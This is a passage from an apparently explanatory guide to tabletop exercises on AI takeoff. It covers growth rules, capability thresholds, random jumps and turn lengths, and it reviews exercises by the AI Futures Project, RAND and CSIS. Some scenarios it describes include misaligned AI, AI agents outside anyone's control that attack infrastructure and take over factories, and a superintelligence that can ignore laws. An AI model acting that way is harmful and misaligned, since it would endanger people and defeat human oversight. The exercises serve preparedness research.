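A ramp changes the pace gradually. For example, m could rise in a straight line from 1 at C = 0.5 to 4 at C = 1.5. The facilitator can still announce the milestone at C = 1, but the pace doesn't jump there. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation does something close to this between milestones.

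Partial credit works well for thresholds that represent an achievement. For example, the designer can split the superhuman coder threshold into writing code, finding bugs, running experiments and supervising other agents. A team masters these skills at C = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and each skill adds 0.75 to m. Anthropic considers a similar approach for its own policy, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder precautions.

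| Rule | Team A, from 1.0 | Team B, from 0.9 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check per turn | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mid-turn crossing | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ramp, one check per turn | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Partial credit, one check per turn | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both teams gain less on the ramp because the facilitator holds m at its starting value for the whole turn.

A steep rise can still be right. When AI does its share of the research 30 times faster, automating the last 5% of the work takes the overall speed-up from 12 to 30. A designer who expects the final human tasks to disappear quickly can reasonably make m change sharply near full automation, and should then give most of the partial credit for the last part. However, a steep rise does not justify making a team wait until its next turn.

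### Signs that players are steering by the threshold

Players who are thinking about the rule rather than the situation ask how many points they need, not what the AI can do, who controls it or whether they can trust it. The orders they write are better evidence of this than their questions. A team may abandon safety work for exactly one turn to get from 0.8 to 1.0, then resume it unchanged. If crossing the threshold triggers inspections, a team may stay at 0.99 for several turns. Rivals may save all their sabotage for whoever is at 0.9, or draft a treaty that limits C without discussing what an AI at that level does.

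In the debrief, the organisers can ask a team whether it would have done the same with the threshold at 1.2. A better test is to draw the threshold secretly in the next session, from a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and tell players only the range. If the one-turn sprints disappear, knowing the exact threshold probably caused them.

Some of this behaviour is realistic, since companies and governments watch thresholds, especially ones with legal or financial consequences. A laboratory's decision to slow down to avoid an inspection may be the most useful result of the day. The designer has to decide in advance whether the threshold is a rule in the game's world, which players should know about, or only a convenience for the facilitator, which they should not know about as far as possible.

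### Does an expected speed-up count?

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is a real-world rule, and the company announced in November 2026 that it had met it. The policy covers the pace of progress as well as the replacement of the company's researchers. To meet the pace test, the company must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. It compares the new pace with that expected rate and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration.

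Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In a game, C rises by 2 that year instead of 1. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the pace of progress is a different measure from researchers' productivity, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either.

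On 9 November the company published the safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, a judgement that rested on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on evidence from its existing ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

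The observed speed-up had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by early November. If people with this much access can disagree, a facilitator shouldn't expect players to settle the question from a one-page briefing.

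When progress is accelerating, AI can advance a lot while a rule waits for observations. In the game where m doubles with each point of C and turns last half a year, suppose a law requires outside inspection once C rises by at least 2 points in a year. If a correct forecast of that rise is enough to trigger the law, inspections begin after one year, when C is 1.21 and will rise by 3.7 over the next twelve months. If inspectors must wait until C has actually risen that much in a year, they begin after two years, when C is 4.93 and research is running about 30 times as fast as it did at the start.

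Forecasts have the opposite weakness: outsiders can't check them. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. In a game, a laboratory has a reason to forecast low if it wants to avoid inspection and high if it is raising money. The rules therefore need to specify whose forecast counts and what happens if it is wrong.

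Whichever test a designer chooses should govern only duties and permissions. m should always depend on a team's actual capability, because expecting faster research does not speed it up. A workable rule for the inspections would be: "A company must admit inspectors from the start of any turn in which the facilitator forecasts that C will rise by 2 or more over the coming year. The inspectors leave if C rises by less than 2 over that year."

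## Adding sudden jumps that players do not expect

A threshold changes the pace at a level the designer chose, so players who know the rules can anticipate the change. Real research also produces surprises, such as a training method that suddenly puts one laboratory a year ahead. To add such a jump to a game, the designer has to decide its size and what triggers it.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years, by dividing the gain by the past yearly rate and subtracting the time that passed. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts the time that passed, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as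 having jumped.

In a game, the past yearly rate is the research multiplier, m. A team with m at 2 that gains 3 points of C in half a year has made 1.5 years of progress at its current pace, so its jump is one year. The same gain would be a jump of 2.5 years for a team with m at 1, and no jump for a team with m at 6. A card worth a fixed number of points therefore matters less as research speeds up. If m doubles with each point of C, one extra point brings the explosion forward by almost nine months at the start of the game, but by only one month at C = 3.

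AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies the measure to 38 historical trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of at least a century. Because thin or noisy data can produce a jump by accident, they then judged which jumps were clear breaks from a well-established trend. Only ten events produced a clear break of a century or more.

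The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their count as a loose upper bound. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no ten-year jump. The ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 also had none, and nor did the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the program that helped start the deep learning boom, won a major competition in 2012. A three-year jump would not have counted in either case, though it would transform a game that covers five years. The study is therefore little help in setting the odds for a tabletop exercise.

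Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the trend one expects. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth. If one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, it never jumped by more than ten years. A takeoff game has the same problem. In the half-year game where m doubles with each point, the fifth turn's gain is a jump of two and a half years when measured against the fourth turn's pace, even though the facilitator has only followed the growth rule. It makes more sense to compare each gain with what the rule predicts for that turn and to call only the excess a jump.

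### How big are jumps in AI?

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is 5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years of progress, or a little over four months. The size of the jump is that figure minus the time between the two releases. If they were two months apart, Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead of the trend.

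The record was high but could be explained. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to just over 174. Epoch AI also revises its scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a score of 166 for that model, three points below its later score. That difference is more than half the gain in question.

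A single index also hides differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which probably matters more for AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An inject that announces a record score should therefore describe what the new system can do, or each team will imagine something different.

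The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, made a larger jump. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130. Epoch AI puts the trend for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini's score came ten or eleven months early. Over the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, the best score had risen by only 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini's score came two years early. These estimates are rough because the margin of error on o1-mini's score alone is several points.

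A jump of between a quarter of a point and two points of C is therefore about as large as the jumps AI has already produced. A designer who wants a ten-point jump needs to justify it with something other than past jumps.

Reasoning models also raised the pace from 6 points a year to 14, which nobody could have known from the first release. AI Impacts normally waits for two jumps in a row before it treats the faster pace as a new trend, and players will face the same uncertainty. If the facilitator looks up m from C, every jump automatically speeds up later research. To make a jump a one-off gain, the facilitator can subtract it from C before looking up m.

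### Dice, cards, injects and schedules

| Device | Chance of at least one jump in five turns | What players can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Roll a die each turn, with a jump on a 6 | 60% | The odds, but not the turn |
| Draw a card each turn from a deck of six with one jump card | 83% | The jump becomes likelier each turn that it fails to appear |
| Facilitator's inject | Up to the facilitator | The facilitator's habits |
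| Hidden schedule written before play | Up to the organisers | Nothing, unless an earlier group has talked |
| Another team's secret research | Up to the players | Quite a lot, if they watch their rivals |

If a die is rolled five times per game, the chance of no 6, and so no jump, is (5/6)⁵, or 40%. Another 40% of games get exactly one jump, and 20% get two or more. With the cards, five games in six get exactly one jump and the rest get none. Both methods average 0.83 jumps per game, but they feel quite different to play.

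If players put each card aside after drawing it, the chance of a jump rises from one in six on the first turn to one in five, one in four, one in three and finally one in two. A team that counts cards will know that a jump is becoming more likely and can hurry. Shuffling the drawn card back in keeps the chance at one in six every turn, as with the die. A deck of eight is a compromise, because the chance rises only from one in eight to one in four over five turns, for a total chance of 62.5%.

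Rising odds are realistic when the laboratories are working through a list of ideas and one of them is sure to succeed, because each failure makes the next idea more likely to work. The die fits better when nobody knows where a breakthrough might come from, or whether there will be one.

Whichever device designers choose, they should check that it doesn't accidentally speed up the whole game. A one-in-six chance of gaining a point adds an average of 0.17 points per turn. Historical trends already include past jumps. In the trends AI Impacts studied, clear jumps of a century or more of progress accounted for 14% of all progress on average. So if the designer forecasts half a point per turn, ordinary progress should fall to 0.33 points to keep the average, including jumps, at half a point.

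A card can tell a story as well as give a number. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes HAIWIRE, an exercise in which players draw a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and have to respond to each one. Hogan and Brennen also make a good case for injects in general, arguing that in a realistic game some important events happen without any player intending them, such as a riot that no leader ordered.

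A facilitator who improvises can fit a jump to the story, but nobody can tell afterwards whether it was typical or rare bad luck. Hogan and Brennen's software, Snow Globe, has the same weakness when a language model runs the game. They prompt the model for surprises with the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", without specifying how likely they should be. However, the software can replay a scenario many times. In a test with two fictional countries, war broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders wanted peace above all, and in 14 of 20 when both were hawks. Organisers could count jumps in the same way before running a scenario with people, though a human facilitator may run the game differently from the model.

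A hidden schedule makes sessions easier to compare because every group faces the same jump on the same turn. But like a threshold tied to a date, the jump comes whatever the players do. The facilitator can partly fix this by tying the jump to an amount of research instead of a turn. For example, the jump could come when the first team accumulates two years of research after the game starts.

### Discoveries from outside the teams

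In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sometimes announces an independent discovery, which is a breakthrough in basic research made by somebody outside the teams. Everyone can use it at once, which may be one reason Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw several teams complete the final technology on the last turn.

Simultaneous arrival is realistic enough. Hong found Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra together at the top of Epoch AI's index about a week after Fable's release. In the game, however, it lowers the chance of a good ending, because each team that deploys the final technology rolls separately for safety and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each team has a 70% chance of a safe system, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three. The facilitator's discovery would roughly halve the chance of a good ending by helping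 two more teams reach the final technology, even though no single system would be less safe.

If the organisers report that races are dangerous, readers need to know whether the players or the facilitator created the race. The organisers could help by recording the turn of each outside discovery and every team's position just before it. The designer could also let each team roll to see whether it can use the discovery straight away, because some laboratories lack the chips or staff to try a published idea.

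### Surprise through secrecy

Progress can surprise players even when it stays on trend. Suppose a laboratory advances by a steady 2 points a year. It reaches C = 2 after the first year and publishes its results, then works in secret for 18 months and reveals a system at C = 5. Its rivals are surprised by the 3-point gain because they assumed the laboratory had made no progress while it was silent. But at 2 points a year, a gain of 3 points takes 18 months, which is how long the laboratory worked in secret, so the jump is zero.

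Intelligence Rising regularly produces this kind of surprise. Teams can keep their research and policy actions secret, and the facilitator rules on them in private. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a company agrees by treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. They also report that late in the game players were often blindsided to learn that a rival had stolen their models or algorithms. Theft produces a jump only for the thief. A team at C = 2 that steals the system at C = 5 gains 3 points in one turn, while the best AI in the world gets no better.

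Secrecy is the easiest device to defend to the players, because the surprise has a cause inside the game and they could have hired spies, protected their models or insisted on inspections. It is also topical, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI research has become much more secretive in recent years. But it requires a separate record for each team, and the surprise may never happen if every team publishes.

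Secret research can't replace the other devices, because it supports different conclusions. Inspectors who visit a secret laboratory every six months would find C at 3, then 4, so nobody would be surprised by 5. They could do nothing about a real breakthrough between visits. An exercise in which every surprise comes from secrecy will make inspections look more effective than they would be in a world with real jumps.

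### Do jumps teach players anything?

Players who lose a carefully negotiated treaty to one die roll may complain that the jump was arbitrary and taught them nothing. They are right when no earlier decision could have helped, because they learn only that luck matters, which they already knew.

The usual reply is that the exercise is meant to prepare players for surprise. Avin and colleagues value role-play partly because it produces unlikely, high-impact events that ordinary forecasting misses. They cite earlier research in which readers rejected any forecast that differed from their own, though they would have accepted the same events in a historical account. They also ask players to supply some of the surprises. Their rule of thumb is that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games taught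 them to respect chance. They compare its role to the Cold War incidents in which one officer's decision probably prevented a nuclear war, and they want policies that work across many possible paths, including discontinuous ones.

This is a good argument for practising surprise, but a jump provides practice only if the players' earlier choices affect how well they cope. A treaty that caps C at 3 may collapse when a laboratory leaps from 2.5 to 4, whereas one that lets any member call an emergency meeting may survive. Players also need time to respond. With the die, the first jump comes on the fifth and last turn in 8% of games, and with the deck of six, in 17%. The organisers can avoid this by rolling only in the first four turns. Raising the chance of a jump on each roll to one in five then keeps the overall chance about the same, at 59%.

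To answer the objection that jumps are arbitrary, the organisers should set the odds and the size of the jump before play, then make all the rolls in advance and seal the results. This prevents the facilitator from using a jump to liven up a dull session or punish the leading team. Players should know the odds but not the results. If they might distrust the facilitator, someone else can keep the sealed results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that some wargames appoint separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, partly to prevent such distrust.

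Rolling in advance also lets the facilitator plant warning signs. A laboratory might stop publishing, or its senior staff might cancel their travel. The signs should be unreliable, as they are in real life. Suppose the chance of a jump next turn is one in six, and the facilitator gives a sign 80% of the time when a jump is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. On average, 5 of every 30 turns precede a jump, and 4 of those have a sign, as do 5 of the other 25. The chance of a jump is therefore 4 in 9, or 44%, after a sign and about 5% without one. Most signs are false alarms, but a team that ignores them loses a lot of information.

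A sudden jump should give players only a few new options. Avin and colleagues found that players with too many technologies to choose from picked at random, took the first one that seemed good enough, or fixated on a distant goal. A team is even less likely to consider many options carefully when the jump has just ruined its plan.

Avin and colleagues hold a debrief straight after play, in which they reveal any hidden state of the world. They also ask what surprised people and record disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. In a game with jumps, the organisers can use the debrief to open the envelope and show the odds, the rolls, the true and false warnings, and each team's real C on every turn. Players can then see whether they missed a sign or never had one, and whether a rival leapt ahead or had kept quiet about its progress. Groups that had no jump need this just as much, because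 a team that spent a turn on emergency plans will otherwise conclude that it wasted the turn, even though it had faced a 60% chance of needing them.

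## Choosing the starting date and the time each turn covers

The length of a turn can change the takeoff as much as the growth rule does. Suppose m doubles with each point of C and the facilitator looks up m once per turn. After two years, C reaches 3 with one-year turns and 4.93 with half-year turns. If the turns get shorter as research speeds up, C can rise without limit in the same two years under the same growth rule.

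### Fixed turns and shrinking turns

Fixed turns all cover the same amount of time, like the two-year turns in Intelligence Rising. Shrinking turns all cover the same amount of AI progress. The facilitator works out how long each one lasts from

turn length in months = 12 × points of C per turn ÷ m

If each turn holds one point, and m starts at 1 and doubles every turn, the turns last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Each turn uses up half of the remaining time. A game that starts in January 2027 therefore reaches mid-November 2028 after four turns but never reaches January 2029, however long the group plays. (These lengths hold m constant within each turn. If m rose continuously, the turns would last 8.7, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months, and the whole series 17 months.)

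The formula soon makes the turns strangely short. The tenth turn covers 17 hours and the fifteenth covers 32 minutes, which is about as long as a group needs to play it. A limit on the research multiplier, m, prevents this. If m can't exceed 10, no turn covers less than 1.2 months.

With fixed half-year turns, elections and laws keep their usual pace while AI outpaces them. In the doubling game, the fifth turn alone contains 15 points of progress, and players can't make any decisions until it ends. Shrinking turns let players make decisions at every stage of AI development, which is better for an exercise about when to deploy a system or stop a training run.

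But shortening the turns also lets players act more often in game time. If a president gets one action per turn, and turns shrink from a year in the first to six weeks in the fourth, the president ends up acting about eight times as often, which the designer probably didn't intend. To avoid this, the rules can allow a number of actions per year instead of per turn, so that a slow institution sits out some of the short turns. The designer can also keep the turns fixed at first and then shorten them in two or three announced steps, such as from six months to three and then to one.

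Designers should check that the turns add up to the period the game is meant to cover. The rules of *Contrary Research Retreat*, a game for five teams with an AI as game master, describe six rounds of about six months each, covering mid-2026 to mid-2028. Six such rounds would last until mid-2029. The extra year would add 50% more progress in a game where progress is steady, but in one with a strong feedback loop it could determine whether an intelligence explosion happens at all.

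### What happens to a law that takes twelve months

Suppose a law takes twelve months from proposal to enforcement, and the turns last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time. If the government proposes the law at the start of turn 1, it takes effect at the end of that turn. If the government waits one turn, the law never takes effect, because the remaining twelve months are divided into infinitely many turns.

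| Time the law takes | In force by the end of, if proposed at the start of turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | turn 1 | turn 2 | turn 3 |
| 6 months | turn 1 | turn 2 | never |
| 9 months | turn 1 | turn 3 | never |
| 12 months | turn 1 | never | never |
| 18 months | turn 2 | never | never |

If m can't exceed 10, the twelve-month law proposed in turn 2 does eventually take effect, but not until turn 6. By then C has risen from 1 to 5.25, so the law applies to AI that is more than four years of progress ahead of the AI the government wrote it for.

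A facilitator who lets every action succeed by the end of its turn hides these delays. In turn 4, the twelve-month law would pass in six weeks. That assumes legislatures speed up as much as AI research does, which few people would defend.

An action that would realistically take longer than the current turn should therefore span several turns. The facilitator can write the completion date on a card and put it on the calendar where everyone can see it, or keep it face down if the action is secret. Until that date, the player who started the action can amend or abandon it, and rivals can lobby against it, sue or find a way round it. Players need to know roughly how long an action takes before they choose it, or they may use their best turn on something that cannot finish in time.

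Some actions don't need a card. A president can telephone Beijing or order a company to stop a training run within a day. AI may shorten slow actions, but usually by less than players hope. If drafting takes three of a law's twelve months and AI makes the drafting ten times faster, the law still takes 9.3 months, because the hearings and votes take as long as before.

When later turns cover less time, players do best to act early and conditionally. A law that passes in turn 1 but applies only once an AI reaches a certain threshold needs no further legislative time when the AI reaches it. Groups rarely think of this unless they can see how little time the later turns will cover, so the organisers should show them the calendar, or at least warn them that later turns will cover less time.

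Different roles also need different amounts of time. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticizes The Endgame, a three-round exercise for about 40 players, for having every faction take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. The game originally included the European Union, but the players representing it apparently found little to do. Short turns can easily cause the same problem, because an institution whose actions each take a year has nothing to report for most of the session.

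A designer can also do without regular turns. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, a chat program in which the players' actions move the game clock forward and language models forecast what each action achieves. A human facilitator can do something similar by moving the calendar to the next date on which an action finishes or a laboratory crosses a threshold. This lets one game include both slow legislation and fast research, but it makes the end of the session harder to predict.

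### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise that starts late in its *AI 2027* scenario and follows a pace the scenario sets in advance. According to the project's *About Us*, play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. Research is speeding up considerably on both sides.

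A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The organisers report more than 30 runs, with participants including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session, says each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI's abilities rose at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

In the scenario's "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, eight months after the exercise starts. If a round covers two months, the players get four rounds before then. Those rounds take two hours, which leaves two more for the briefing, the aftermath and the debrief.

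The organisers start in April 2027 because it is the last period in their scenario "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought no government was likely to intervene in a major way before somebody had automated research engineering, and no company was likely to become secure enough soon to keep China out. After that point, they expected governments to consider extreme moves, which could take the scenario in many directions.

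This is a sensible point for players to take over. But starting this late means the sessions can't test the organisers' assumption that governments will do little before the superhuman coder arrives, because nobody plays that period.

The calendar year matters less than the pace of takeoff, though it does affect some things. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which presents a different scenario, the AI Futures Project expects that events would be much the same in 2030 or 2035 because they depend more on the speed of takeoff. But an eight-month game that starts in April 2027 includes no American presidential election, while one that starts a year later includes the vote and almost the whole campaign. Someone playing a president who is about to leave office may make very different choices.

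The organisers describe how often outcomes occur with words like "most" and "sometimes" rather than counts. Most sessions end with superintelligence. In some, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not in others. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

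Several of these outcomes depend heavily on the rules. The timetable leads to superintelligence unless somebody stops it, and the story opens with a successful theft, which makes players more likely to try hacking. In Adler's session, dice determined the AI's starting values, so how often it turns out to be misaligned depends partly on the odds the organisers chose. We can learn more from the invasions, the wars and the passive governments, because the players had other options.

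The exercise and the scenario aren't independent evidence for each other. The team drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of participants, when it wrote *AI 2027*, and the exercise now follows *AI 2027*. If both contain a government that is slow to realize what is happening, both reflect the same group's view of the future.

### Does a scripted pace decide the result?

An exercise that opens with a superhuman coder and then follows a timetable to superintelligence assumes a fast takeoff before anyone plays. If the organisers conclude that governments react too late, they may only be restating their timetable. For example, suppose play starts in April 2027 and the timetable puts superintelligence in December. However skilled the players are, a law that takes twelve months to come into force will do so four months after superintelligence, even if they propose it in the first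 minute.

An adaptation of the exercise shows how easily players can mistake a timeline chosen by the designers for a finding. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw for a version set in January 2029. They played four rounds in three hours, and after the second they were told that American laboratories had built artificial general intelligence. The organisers concluded, among other lessons, that conventional tactics such as public pressure "lacked time to mature". One participant left believing even more strongly that the time for influencing the future of animals was running out fast.

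The game is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. If each round covered three months, a campaign that started in the first round had six months before the announcement, and many real campaigns take years. The other results depend less on how much time each round covered. A campaign in Africa against factory-farmed chicken from a Chinese programme had little effect because the chicken was affordable and available, and more time might not have changed that. When the European Union blocked the same chicken, China gained access by offering a cage-free version. Sentient Futures offers the results as a starting point for exploring strategies and warns against reading them as a prediction.

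The answer to this objection is that the exercise is conditional. Adler describes its purpose as exploring what happens if AI develops as quickly as in *AI 2027*. A hospital can rehearse for a train crash without claiming that one is likely, and still learn useful things, such as that two departments were each waiting for the other to call the ambulances. Players in a fast-takeoff exercise can likewise learn that nobody had the authority to order a shutdown, or that the president heard about the theft from the newspapers.

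This is a good defence of running the exercise, but it only applies to conditional conclusions. It is fair to report that governments could not keep up with an eight-month takeoff, but the claim that they will not keep up with AI also needs evidence that takeoff will be that fast. The organisers have argued for that separately, and many informed people still disagree. The project's date was also less firm than it looks. The AI Futures Project explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while its median dates were somewhat later.

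Without running another game, organisers can sometimes tell whether an action came too late because of the players' choices or because of the game's timeline. They compare how long the action needed with how long the players had. If a treaty needed a year and superintelligence was eight months away, the players could not have finished it in time. If the president could have ordered inspections in a day but waited until the third round, the players caused the delay, though the briefing or another rule may have encouraged it.

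### Rerunning the exercise at another pace

A better test is to play the same exercise at a different speed, with the same roles, opening events and number of rounds, changing only how much scenario time each round covers. In the example below, the fast game follows the scenario's timetable, and each round of the slow game covers four times as much time. The superhuman AI researcher, the next milestone after the coder, arrives in August 2027 in the fast game and August 2028 in the slow one.

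| Action, started in April 2027 | Finished | Fast game, superintelligence in December 2027 | Slow game, superintelligence in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 1 month | May 2027 | 3 months before the AI researcher | 15 months before the AI researcher |
| Emergency law, 6 months | October 2027 | 2 months after the AI researcher | 10 months before the AI researcher |
| Ordinary law, 12 months | April 2028 | 4 months after superintelligence | 4 months before the AI researcher |
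| Chip factory, 36 months | April 2030 | 28 months after superintelligence | 4 months after superintelligence |

If governments in the slow game legislate in time, the earlier failure came mainly from the pace. If they have a year to spare and still do nothing until the last round, pace alone doesn't explain the delay. Warnings might not persuade people until the damage is visible, or players might save their boldest moves for the end because they know when the session finishes. Hiding the number of rounds would help organisers distinguish between these explanations.

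Comparing fast games with slow ones takes more sessions than most organisers can run. Suppose governments act too late in nine of ten fast games and in five of ten slow ones. Even if the pace made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. Notes on when each player first considered an action, and why they put it off, may therefore be more useful than a tally of endings.

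Changing the pace also takes work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told the makers of grim that his team needed about a month of working time to refine its rules and printed materials, and that varying the starting situation or the takeoff speed took a lot of effort. The team also lacked experts for some important roles, such as the Chinese government. Outsiders can't easily run the test for the team. One person who wanted to help build the online version commented on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's appeal for a developer, that they had found "precious little mechanical information" about the exercise.

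For the slow game in this test, stretching the original eight months is less interesting as fiction but gives a cleaner comparison than using the slower timetable in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) puts superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing decisive, and in 2040 if they do. The later date depends on a deal between the two governments. Players who started with the deal in place would face different politics as well as a different pace, and nobody could tell which had changed the outcome.

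### Starting after the jump

Some exercises avoid the growth rule by starting after the AI has advanced. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series uses a "Day After" format, in which a crisis has begun and the players advise the American president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and said their purpose was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the American government for help.

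RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025 and has described it in more detail. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who was behind it. The second turn is set one week later, when the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

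RAND starts with the crisis because it expects American policy on advanced AI to develop more through emergencies than through laws passed in advance. The format also has practical advantages. Players need no preparation, so the organisers can run the same crisis with many groups. They can also ignore AI progress during play, because in one week C rises by only 0.04 points if m is 2, and by 0.2 if m is 10.

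The groups' choices can be revealing because everyone starts from the same facts. Players who blamed China wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China to contain it. They saw these responses as incompatible, so one of their main requests was for a way to quickly identify the attacker. That conclusion doesn't depend on how fast AI improved before the attack.

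The format skips the period before the attack, so the players had no chance to prepare the things they asked for: a detailed response plan, backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to Beijing. RAND also told them to assume that the world 12 to 18 months in the future would be as vulnerable as it was when they played. Their complaint that existing defences were inadequate therefore partly repeats that assumption.

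A late start also builds in an assumption about the speed of takeoff. If AI agents can seize factories but the world has otherwise hardly changed, the scenario implies a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, companies and governments would probably have spent years dealing with weaker versions of the same agents.

RAND's European exercises have a similar limitation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals exploit a state-backed AI model. In the second, a rival model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone can download it, so the government loses the influence it had over the first developer. The officials found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, but a two-turn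 emergency makes that finding hard to avoid. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. This second problem arose among the participants themselves, and it supports their request for thresholds agreed beforehand.

A designer can make a capability jump less speculative by basing it on an AI that already exists. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran an exercise for members of Congress. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the premise is that China obtains AI at the level of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the scenario begins in summer 2027, and a bipartisan group plays Washington while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine plays Beijing. Players in such a game only have to imagine a rival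 with a known technology, but the game can't prepare them for abilities that no existing model has.

Organisers can return to some of the missing period afterwards. In some of its sessions, RAND asks players at the end what people could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis. It also plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players the means to identify the attacker quickly. Organisers can combine the two ideas. After the first crisis, the facilitator moves the calendar back a year and gives the players a limited budget for preparations, each with a realistic completion date. The group then plays the same crisis again with only the preparations it finished in time, so backups that take eighteen months to build would not be available.

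## Keeping the game going through an intelligence explosion

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, superintelligence can arrive with an hour or more of the session left. If one company then owns an AI that can do nearly anything, the other players may have no decisions left that matter. The company can ignore any law Congress passes, and its AI will stop a cyberattack from China. The person playing the president, after a morning of negotiating, can only wait to hear what happened to the world.

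The growth rule doesn't solve this. In the game where m doubles with each point, C becomes infinite after 1.44 years, and knowing that C is 400 doesn't help players decide whether the AI can shoot down a missile. Capping m keeps the numbers readable but doesn't answer that question either. Designers therefore also need a rule for what an AI achieves with its capability. They have at least six options, which they can combine.

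| Option | What players can learn | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| End the game at superintelligence | How they behave on the way there | Earlier choices settle everything that follows |
| Let someone play the AI, with goals drawn by dice | How far they trust an AI whose goals they don't know | The odds of each set of goals |
| Judge the result the AI wants instead of the player's plan | Which preparations would still help against a cleverer opponent | The facilitator can tell what is possible |
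| Keep the delays for factories, chips and institutions | Which physical things are worth controlling | AI can't quickly remove those delays |
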